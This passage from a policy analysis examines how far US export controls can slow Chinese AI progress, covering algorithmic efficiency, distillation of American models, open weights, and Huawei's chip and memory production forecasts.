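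| Researchers | Companies and universities in many countries | Migration and return | Visa rules, better offers elsewhere | Years to train, weeks to move |
| Data | The public web, data vendors, companies with many users | Downloads and purchases | Contracts, limits on vendors | Days if public |
| Model weights | The developer, or everyone after an open release | Downloads or theft | Good security, no open release | Hours |
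| Model outputs | Companies that run the models | Customer accounts, sometimes through resellers | Closed accounts, technical safeguards | As fast as the model answers |

### Published methods

Today's language models use a neural-network design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Fortune (2024) points out that OpenAI could not have built ChatGPT without openly published research on transformers. According to Sastry and colleagues, the transformer's inventors used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had. The advance came from a new idea, which publication made available to everyone.

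The Chinese company Tencent used American methods to get more out of the Nvidia chips that American rules then allowed it to buy. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examines the training code that Tencent released with its language model Hunyuan-Large in November 2024. Tencent split the model across many chips with DeepSpeed, a software library from Microsoft, and stored numbers in a compact format that Google had introduced in 2019.

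Gupta and colleagues conclude that hardware controls are futile. Their example doesn't establish that, because American companies can use the same methods on better chips, but it does show that export law does little to restrict published work. A government could stop these methods from spreading only by getting its own developers to publish less, and researchers elsewhere would keep publishing.

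### Why old capabilities get cheaper

The access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe comes partly from better chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy in AI chips doubled about every two years. Much of the rest comes from better software. In 2020, OpenAI needed at least $4.6 million of cloud computing to train GPT-3, an early large language model. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that.

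"Software" here includes data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but now they filter the text heavily and add examples written by other models. Ho's best guess is that developers need about ten times less training compute each year to reach the same level of capability, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between two and 50.

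Suppose a leader trains a model with 100 units of compute while a follower has only 10. This ratio is realistic, since Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If both sides have the same methods and efficiency improves tenfold a year, the follower can match the leader's original model a year later with its 10 units.

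But the leader's 100 units now do the work of 1,000, which is the performance effect, so the leader is still ten times ahead. It will probably have bought more compute too, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. With 500 units, the leader does the work of 5,000. The follower reached the old level on time but is now 50 times behind. By the earlier formula for changing lags, the follower also falls about five months further behind in that year. A follower that adds compute as fast as the leader would not fall further behind.

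How long a follower must wait depends heavily on the yearly gain from better algorithms, and estimates of that gain vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which studied the cost of running models rather than training them, attributes a threefold yearly gain to algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic. The highest figures come from the AI research nonprofit MIRI, whose *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) analyzes models from 2023 to 2025 and gives 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how one averages the results.

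| Yearly efficiency gain | Source | Wait for a developer with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Epoch AI, low end of range | 40 months |
| 3-fold | *The Price of Progress* | 25 months |
| 4-fold | Amodei | 20 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 12 months |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 10 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months |

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds the same problem across the literature, with sources disagreeing by a factor of about ten. They disagree partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figures are for catching up, meaning the fall in compute needed to reach a level that somebody has already reached. A follower can take shortcuts that a pioneer can't, such as learning from the pioneer's model. The higher figures may therefore be more relevant to a rival, but they rest on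 few models and a choice of averaging method.

The example also assumes that a new method helps both sides equally, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced. According to Epoch AI's summary of the results, the transformer needed about six times less compute than the LSTM for small models trained with 10^15 calculations, and 26 times less for models trained with 30 times more compute. If this pattern holds for large models, a published method helps a developer with more chips more, so an embargo on chips also reduces what the rival gains from published research. Whether it holds is very uncertain, because the experiments stopped at about 10^18 calculations and the largest training runs now exceed 10^26.

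### Secrets, and the people who know them

Leading developers have become much more secretive. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. The newest methods therefore spread mainly through leaks, parallel discovery and employees who change companies. In 2024, Fortune raised the concern that AI researchers with new doctorates were flocking to large companies, which would keep still more research secret.

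This is a serious reply to the view that nobody can withhold AI methods. If the important knowledge is now what a few teams have learned by running enormous training jobs, AI looks more like jet engines than encryption. Training on a very large number of chips is a hard engineering problem, and a rival with few chips gets little practice at it. Such a rival may also struggle to invent new methods. A University of Chicago team found that the largest past advances took a great deal of compute to develop and validate, as one of its members reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

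Copying takes less effort than inventing, however. A follower who knows that an approach works can skip most of the experiments that failed, just as Soviet physicists gained from knowing that an atomic bomb was possible. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one laboratory takes the lead with a new approach, others work out what it did, and the gap closes. In 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek seemed to catch up within months.

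The record since 2023 also suggests that secrecy delays a rival by months rather than years. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. Because Chinese developers were also short of chips, secrecy alone is unlikely to have caused more than that delay. Another weakness in the comparison with jet engines is that a fighter engine that fails once may kill the pilot, while a slightly inferior language model is still useful, and its developer can correct and retest it the same day.

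It is hard to cut a rival off from technical knowledge that people carry with them. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* counts skilled people among China's advantages in AI, along with data and manufacturing capacity. The United States can't withhold researchers whom Chinese universities train and Chinese companies employ. It can compete for them, and its export rules mostly allow foreign engineers to work in American laboratories. These engineers add to American progress while they are there and may later take home what they learned, so a ban on hiring them would stop both the contribution and the transfer of knowledge.

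The effect of a ban would depend on how many foreign researchers stay for good and how close those who leave get to the most valuable secrets. Stopping experienced engineers from leaving is a separate problem. Britain tried to keep its textile workers from emigrating, but Samuel Slater left anyway. A leading laboratory can divide its secrets among many employees so that no single departure gives away a whole training method. But one person can carry an idea much more easily than a whole team's experience, so a rival who recruits one person will probably learn what to try sooner than how to make it work.

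### Data

Export controls cannot block access to most training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year and now contain trillions of data points. For years, most of this data was text from the public web, which Chinese developers could download as easily as American ones.

Developers increasingly pay for data too. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have billions of dollars in data-related costs. Some of this money buys simulated tasks for models to practise on. A government could forbid its data vendors to sell to a rival. But Sastry and colleagues note that vendors already send much of their data labelling to low-wage countries, so the rival could hire people there directly or use its own workers. Buying from American vendors may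 save a Chinese developer time, but they sell nothing that only American workers can produce.

The most useful data that a rival can't easily make for itself may be the answers of the best American models.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute used to train the teacher. DistilBERT handled much simpler tasks than current models do, so the same saving may not apply to current models.

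Distillation also works across borders and between competitors. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents on the practice. A former engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train one of Alibaba's models further, without having to ship chips, steal weights or hire anyone from OpenAI.

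Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by others. Distillation is a poor way to overtake a leader, but it can help a follower keep pace, since each better teacher model provides better training material.

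American companies forbid distillation in their terms of use, with some exceptions. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of exchanging more than 16 million messages with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these messages and DeepSeek for about 150,000, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. These numbers don't measure what each developer gained, because a few thousand well-chosen answers to hard questions may improve a model more than millions of answers to easy ones.

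At meetings in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned their Chinese counterparts that some of this activity could amount to theft of intellectual property, AsiaOne reports. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments. In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. But distillation itself is not illegal, and Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US government had neither put the companies on the Entity List over it nor issued a comprehensive policy against it.

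American companies therefore did most of the blocking themselves. In October, Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which had been one way to extract a model's reasoning, and separated its models from one another more strictly. OpenAI also tightened its restrictions. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported in November that these measures and new chip rules were cutting Chinese developers off from methods they had long relied on.

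The Information reported in *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* that many Chinese developers had turned to Google's models. CoCom had the same problem with competing sellers of milling machines, but distillation doesn't require a willing supplier. Even if Google doesn't want Chinese developers to distil Gemini, it would have to detect them about as well as its competitors do to protect the American lead.

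### How much Chinese models owe to distillation

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a stake in the answer, because the American view makes the Chinese gains look borrowed and the Chinese developers want credit for them.

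Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, barred researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. If the report is right, ByteDance's leadership thought that distillation would have sped up the company's progress. The size of the effect is harder to estimate, because that would require comparing ByteDance's models with those of Chinese developers that distilled, and allowing for differences in money, chips and staff.

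The autumn crackdown could provide another test. If distillation was the main reason the gap narrowed, the gap should widen during 2027 as Chinese developers lose access to the newest teacher models. But the American rule on renting chips abroad took effect in November 2026, within weeks of the new safeguards, so either could cause a wider gap. An unchanged gap would also be hard to interpret, because the move to Gemini means that access to American models probably hasn't stopped. Comparing skills might provide the best evidence, since distillation should matter most where a teacher's written answers contain most of what the student needs.

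### Open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back, and anyone can run the model on their own machines or train it further. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023 for research and commercial use. Woodward and Rogoyski note that American companies such as Meta pioneered these releases, but Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Alibaba, now lead in them. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues write that China's shift to open weights grew out of the scramble that followed ChatGPT and the first broad chip controls in late 2022.

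A ban on publishing American model weights would therefore deny China much less today than it would have in 2023. An article in Just Security argues more broadly that a strategy of guarding chokepoints may rest on outdated assumptions about where the chokepoints are.

How good the open models are depends on what is tested. On 16 July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and planned to publish its full weights within eleven days. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cites the model as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. In May, Amodei had estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Kimi K3 rivalled leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on important benchmarks.

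But those benchmarks did not test the capabilities Amodei meant. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking skills directly. The institutes gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which lets an attacker run any program, while the best closed models averaged about 20 out of 41. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The institutes had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got weaker results from them.

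An open model that breaks into a simulated company network even once in ten attempts has crossed an important threshold, and American export rules don't govern who downloads it from a Chinese developer.

### Cutting off foreign users

In June 2026 the United States restricted access to finished models directly. The Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before providing its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The American Action Forum says the government was concerned about the models' cyber capabilities and a reported way to bypass their safeguards.

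Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning. The department also authorised release to specific trusted partners, according to a legal update that Woodward and Rogoyski cite.

The episode shows that a government can completely withhold a model that runs only on its developer's computers with one order to one company, without customs officers or foreign allies. Yet the government could not recover answers that Chinese developers had already collected, and a rival could still learn from other American models. Another drawback was that Anthropic had to cut off American customers along with foreign ones to comply. A company that verified its users' nationality in advance could apply such an order more narrowly, though people who used 24,000 fraudulent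 accounts would presumably try to defeat that check too.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries that lack their own frontier developers to keep open-weight models in case of another such order. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, so a restriction that frightens allies could win customers for the rival.

### The 2022 verdict in 2026

Hwang and Weinstein expected restricted technologies to become commodities. That has held up well, and it happens far faster in AI than it did with satellites. Even by the lowest estimates above, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can reach an old level of performance in a few years. Hwang and Weinstein also assumed a motivated rival, which fits AsiaOne's report that the Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing.

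The picture of many interchangeable suppliers fits less well than it did. It still describes older methods and open models, but only a few companies, most of them American, have the most capable models, and they now hide their methods and police their customers. By Hwang and Weinstein's own rule, restrictions should work better on those models than on AI in general. But their satellite case was about a country trying to acquire what others already had, whereas Chinese developers now invent methods and publish models that Americans use. An American embargo affects that part of China's progress only through the chips it runs on.

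## AI chips and the machines that make them

The strongest case for a long-lasting American lead is in hardware. Anyone can copy a published training method in days, but no other company has matched the EUV machines that ASML's customers have used for mass production since 2019. EUV lithography would meet about six of the seven conditions in the test that separated encryption from jet engines. One company sells the machines, the Dutch government withholds them from China, and officials can easily track a machine the size of a bus. The only condition it clearly fails is that the target be weak, because China has money, engineers and a huge home market. The outcome is still unknown, so hindsight can't have influenced the score.

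### Printing fine patterns without EUV

A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on a wafer, the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts its chips. How fine the pattern can be depends mostly on the wavelength of the light:

smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one printed line to the next. The numerical aperture describes how wide an angle of light the optics gather, and k is a factor that engineers can lower to about 0.3 with good technique. SMIC prints with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Its best machines, called immersion machines, keep a film of water under the lens and reach an aperture of 1.35, which gives a half-pitch of about 43 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so even with an aperture of 0.33 the half-pitch is about 12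 nanometres.

Factories can get past the DUV limit by multipatterning, which means printing one set of lines and then printing more lines in the gaps. Every extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres, so the factory finishes fewer wafers and spoils more chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5-nanometre-class process this decade. (The number is only a label and doesn't measure any part of the chip.)

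The result is a gap in transistor density. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. SMIC's next process should be only about 20 percent denser. TSMC is improving too, so Epoch AI expects it to keep a roughly twofold advantage through 2030.

### From density to total output

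A company's yearly output of compute is the number of working chips it finishes multiplied by what each chip can do. A company with less dense transistors can put more silicon into each chip, but large pieces of silicon are harder to make without a flaw. If defects land at random, the yield, or share of pieces that work, is roughly:

yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × area)

In Epoch AI's example, 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work. At the same defect density, only 12 percent of chips would work if they were 800 square millimetres, which is close to the largest size a lithography machine can print.

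This probably explains why Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, contains less silicon than the Ascend 910C of 2025. The 910C has two dies (single pieces of silicon) of about 665 square millimetres each, and many of them reportedly came from TSMC. The 950 depends much more on SMIC and has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. At the defect density in the phone example, the smaller dies would raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent, so each wafer would provide about twice as much usable silicon.

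Huawei originally planned to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, which is due in 2028. Transistor density will hardly rise over that period, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Both are risky, because one failed connection can ruin a package full of good parts. Nvidia is also enlarging its packages, and its chips are already denser.

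### Why memory is the tightest limit in 2026

An AI processor needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside it, or it wastes much of its speed waiting for data. Three companies sell almost all of this memory. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that SK Hynix had 50 percent of world HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent.

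The United States tightened its controls on HBM for China in December 2024. Before the rule took effect, Chinese companies had bought about 13 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of them and will use up the last in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production this year starts from the memory available for each chip:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
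| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Only 16 percent of these 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM, and half use no HBM. The chips without HBM are better at processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but moves relatively little data, than at generating the answer.

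The figure of 240,000 may be too high. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT, China's biggest memory maker, has started producing small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type of memory. But Popa, citing Reuters, put its yield in October at 20 to 30 percent, against about 70 percent at SK Hynix. At 25 percent, CXMT has to make nearly three times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of good ones. In tests, CXMT's product performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping memory under its own name without identifying the manufacturer. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has also told some customers to find their own HBM.

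Huawei is also working on HBM design. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) describes a design with twice as many data pins in a given area as the HBM that the Korean companies now mass-produce. A better design won't relieve the shortage until a Chinese factory can make it with a reasonable yield.

### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI published its forecast in early September 2026. For later years, it starts from SemiAnalysis' estimates of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM. These rise from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI adds a tenth as much from XMC, a smaller Chinese company, and assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75 to 65 percent as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It then calculates how many chips this memory could supply, allowing for yields and a five-month production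 time, and converts them to H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip from 2022. It calculates Nvidia's output from the company's share of the world's HBM.

Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026 are 1.5 million chips from Huawei and 5.9 million from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also about seven times as powerful on average, so Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million. That puts Huawei's output of compute at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

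By 2028, Huawei's output could be only about 1 percent of Nvidia's. That sounds like a collapse, but the 2028 figure counts only chips with Chinese HBM, while the 2026 figure includes the stockpile, smuggled memory and chips without HBM. When both years count only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's advantage falls by half:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei's output with Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
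| Usable HBM | 73-fold | 11-fold |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7-fold | 9-fold |
| Total compute (the two multiplied) | About 200-fold | About 100-fold |

In 2026 Huawei is mainly short of memory. By 2028 it should have much more, but Nvidia will pair each gigabyte with nine times as much computing power, so the weakness of Huawei's chips will matter nearly as much as the memory shortage. Even at the extremes of the confidence intervals, Nvidia's advantage stays above twentyfold. The estimates assume that SMIC can make enough processors to go with the memory. If it can't, Huawei will produce less than estimated.

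The earlier formula converts Nvidia's 26-fold advantage in 2026 into a lag. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to roughly double each year until 2028, and at that rate the lag is about four and a half years. Nvidia grew faster before 2026, so the true lag is probably somewhat shorter.

Huawei's chips are about as far behind. At the same numerical precision, its Ascend 950 does half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The Ascend 970, expected in late 2028, should be the first to come close to Nvidia's B200 from late 2024. Epoch AI therefore estimates that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Nvidia's advantage per chip could still grow from about 7-fold to 17.5-fold in 2027, as it moves to its Rubin generation.

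The controls didn't cause all of this lag. SMIC began mass-producing 14-nanometre chips in 2019, about four years after TSMC reached the comparable generation, and by then the Dutch government had only just begun to block SMIC's access to EUV.

Comparing chips by calculations per second also exaggerates Nvidia's advantage for some tasks. When a model writes an answer, the processor spends much of its time fetching data from memory, so memory bandwidth often matters more than calculation speed. Measured by total memory bandwidth, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028. Epoch AI guesses that Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, a buyer gets the same bandwidth per dollar from either.

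Huawei announced a faster schedule within weeks of the forecast. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that one version of the Ascend 960, which had been due in late 2027, is now due in the first quarter of that year, with 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of the 950. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary that Epoch AI published on 24 September, takes the new plans into account. Huawei now aims for a sevenfold gain over two generations instead of fourfold, partly by designing its chips for less precise numbers, which take less silicon to process. Somala and Bye still expect Huawei to be around four years behind Nvidia through 2030, in both chip performance and total output. An earlier launch would also do little to raise Huawei's output if it can't get the memory.

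### Stress tests

Epoch AI also tested scenarios far more favourable to Huawei. In one, Huawei smuggles ten times as much usable HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories can supply. This would cost over $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible. It would raise Huawei's output from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million, but Nvidia would still produce nine times as much.

The other scenario is a very fast expansion of Chinese memory production. Some analysts expect Chinese companies to process 1.4 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030. Epoch AI assumed 2 million, with 30 percent going to HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce roughly 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia is producing more than that in 2026, so Huawei would still be more than four years behind. This calculation is much rougher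 than the others because it depends on a chip whose specifications Huawei hasn't published.

Data centres offer a separate check on the gap in computing power between China and the United States. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest by AI computing capacity. They estimate it has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. One site can't establish a national total, but this estimate is consistent with a very large gap.

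Huawei supplies only part of the compute that Chinese developers use, because they also rent American chips abroad and obtain smuggled ones. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) traces the smuggled chips through trade statistics. On the American side, the comparison with Nvidia leaves out the AI chips of Google, AMD and other companies.

### What could break the forecast

Huawei's main hope of overcoming the density limit is its plan to bond one layer of processor circuits on top of another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two layers fit up to twice as many transistors into the same area, and signals can take a short vertical path instead of a long horizontal one.

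Huawei announced its target for this technique in May 2026, but news reports differ on what the target is. According to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026), Huawei will start making 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031. Caixin's *Tech Brief (May 26)* (2026) reports only that Huawei expects to match the performance of such chips. According to Epoch AI, the stacked chip would match a 1.4-nanometre chip only in transistors per square millimetre. Its transistors would still be of the 5-nanometre class, so it would use more power and cost more to make.

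The first chip to use LogicFolding is a 2026 phone processor. Huawei reports that it is 54 percent denser than its predecessor and uses 41 percent less power, though the power saving requires a lower clock speed. AI chips are much harder to stack because they are larger and run far hotter. In Epoch AI's yield example, about half of two-layer phone processors would work, but only about 1 percent of two-layer stacks with 800-square-millimetre dies would. Testing the dies before bonding them could avoid some of this waste. Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030, while Nvidia will reportedly stack layers from TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process in 2028.

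Export controls hinder chip stacking less than they hinder lithography. China can still import most of the machines that align and bond wafers, largely from European companies. Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, made 45 percent of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of that year. The controls do cover machines that fill the vertical connections with metal, which Huawei will need for stacks of three or more layers. The United States and its allies could still restrict bonding machines, so this part of the forecast depends on policy as well as engineering. Allied governments could also loosen controls on HBM or lithography, which would make the forecast too pessimistic about Huawei.

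Better software could help Huawei sooner. The software that developers use to program Ascend chips is years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, couldn't complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. As Chinese developers run more of their work on Ascend, they will find faults that Huawei can fix. The potential gain is large. When SemiAnalysis tested two programs for running models on the same Nvidia system, one produced nearly five times as much text as the other. But even if Huawei achieved a fivefold improvement and Nvidia none, Huawei's output would rise only from the equivalent of 4 percent of Nvidia's to 20 percent.

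Huawei also links far more chips into one system, with 8,192 in its newest design compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. That lets weak chips work together on a large model, although data moves more slowly between distant parts of the system. Linking chips doesn't increase the number Huawei can make. Even very high production would allow only about 600 of these systems by 2027, McGuire estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a study for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank.

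### How earlier forecasts turned out

McGuire argued for keeping the controls in December 2025, nine months before Epoch AI's forecast. In his median case, Huawei would make 400,000 AI chips in 2025 and 1 million in 2026. His high case, which he considered very aggressive, doubled both figures. Epoch AI has since estimated that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, matching his high case, and its figure for 2026 is halfway between his two cases. The US Commerce Department was much further off when it said in June 2025 that all of China would make 200,000 AI chips that year.

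Yet McGuire's main conclusion hardly depended on the count. In his high case, Huawei produced about 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, close to Epoch AI's figure. With a gap this wide, a forecaster can be wrong by a factor of two about Huawei's chips and still be right that Nvidia is far ahead. The two studies also agree that Nvidia's best chip will be about 17 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027, but both took the figures from the companies' published plans, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Huawei has since replaced the plan they used, a September 2025 roadmap covered in Caixin's *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China* (2025).

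People underestimated Huawei's output partly because much of it relied on parts made outside China. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, and the high-bandwidth memory came largely from South Korea. Even a correct estimate of what Chinese factories could make would therefore have understated what Huawei could ship.

The best-known surprise came in August 2023, when Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone during a visit to China by Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. The research firm TechInsights took the phone apart and found a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. The processor was much more advanced than the 14-to-16-nanometre limit in the October 2022 chip controls, so many people concluded that the controls had failed.

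The Mate 60 Pro's processor should have been less of a surprise. TSMC had begun mass-producing 7-nanometre chips in 2018 with DUV machines, and SMIC had machines of the same kind. In July 2022, before the controls, TechInsights found a simpler 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine. Raimondo told Congress in September 2023 that the government had no evidence that China could make such chips at scale. Huawei's phones now sell in the tens of millions, so her reassurance no longer holds for phones. But three years after the Mate 60 Pro, SMIC's best process is still in the 5-to-7-nanometre class, about as far as one would expect a factory to get without EUV.

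Predictions about Chinese machines have tended to be too optimistic. In 2020, Chinese media reported that a domestic immersion machine for 28-nanometre chips would be ready in 2021 or 2022. According to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), the first five such machines were delivered this July, and the factories are still testing them. Li's *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (2026) describes this as a step towards limited commercial use.

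| Prediction | Predicted | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese media, 2020: first domestic immersion machine | 2021–22 | First five delivered in July 2026 |
| US Commerce Department, June 2025: Chinese AI chips in 2025 | 200,000 | 800,000 from Huawei alone |
| McGuire, December 2025: Huawei AI chips in 2025 | 400,000, or 800,000 in the high case | 800,000 |
| McGuire, December 2025: Huawei AI chips in 2026 | 1 million, or 2 million in the high case | 1.5 million |

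The later figures for chips are Epoch AI's estimates, since Huawei doesn't publish a count. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but in them Americans underestimated what Chinese companies could do with foreign machines and parts, while Chinese reports underestimated how long it would take to replace them. Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 depends mostly on replacing foreign memory, so the American errors of 2023 and 2025 are not a strong reason to expect China to exceed it.

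### EUV machines and the years after 2030

China's lithography industry is still very small. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares Chinese production of five DUV machines a year with ASML's 130. Chinese companies have done much better with machines that etch silicon or lay down thin films.

China also has a prototype EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed it early that year with the help of former ASML engineers. The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. James reports that the prototype still hadn't made a working chip as of August 2026.

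In October 2026 a Shanghai company, Langdao Silex, showed a separate EUV light source and claimed that 90 percent of its components were Chinese. Its power is 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML needed about 250 watts for mass production, because a weaker light takes longer to expose each wafer. Langdao Silex promises a commercial product in three to five years. But an EUV machine also needs extremely smooth mirrors and a stage that positions the wafer to within nanometres.

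Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thought China's announcements of progress might be meant partly to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are pointless. Another South Korean professor, Kim Hyung-joon, pointed out that state-funded projects need results to show. Ahn also said he had yet to hear of mass production with a DUV machine that China announced a few years earlier.

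ASML's history provides a rough base rate. ASML delivered its first EUV prototypes to research centres in 2006, and its customers began mass production in 2019, 13 years later. If China took as long from early 2025, it would reach mass production in 2038, or in 2031 at twice ASML's speed. Chinese engineers know the method works, and some of them have worked on ASML's machines. But ASML could buy its mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and its light sources from Cymer in California, while China has to develop its own versions of both.

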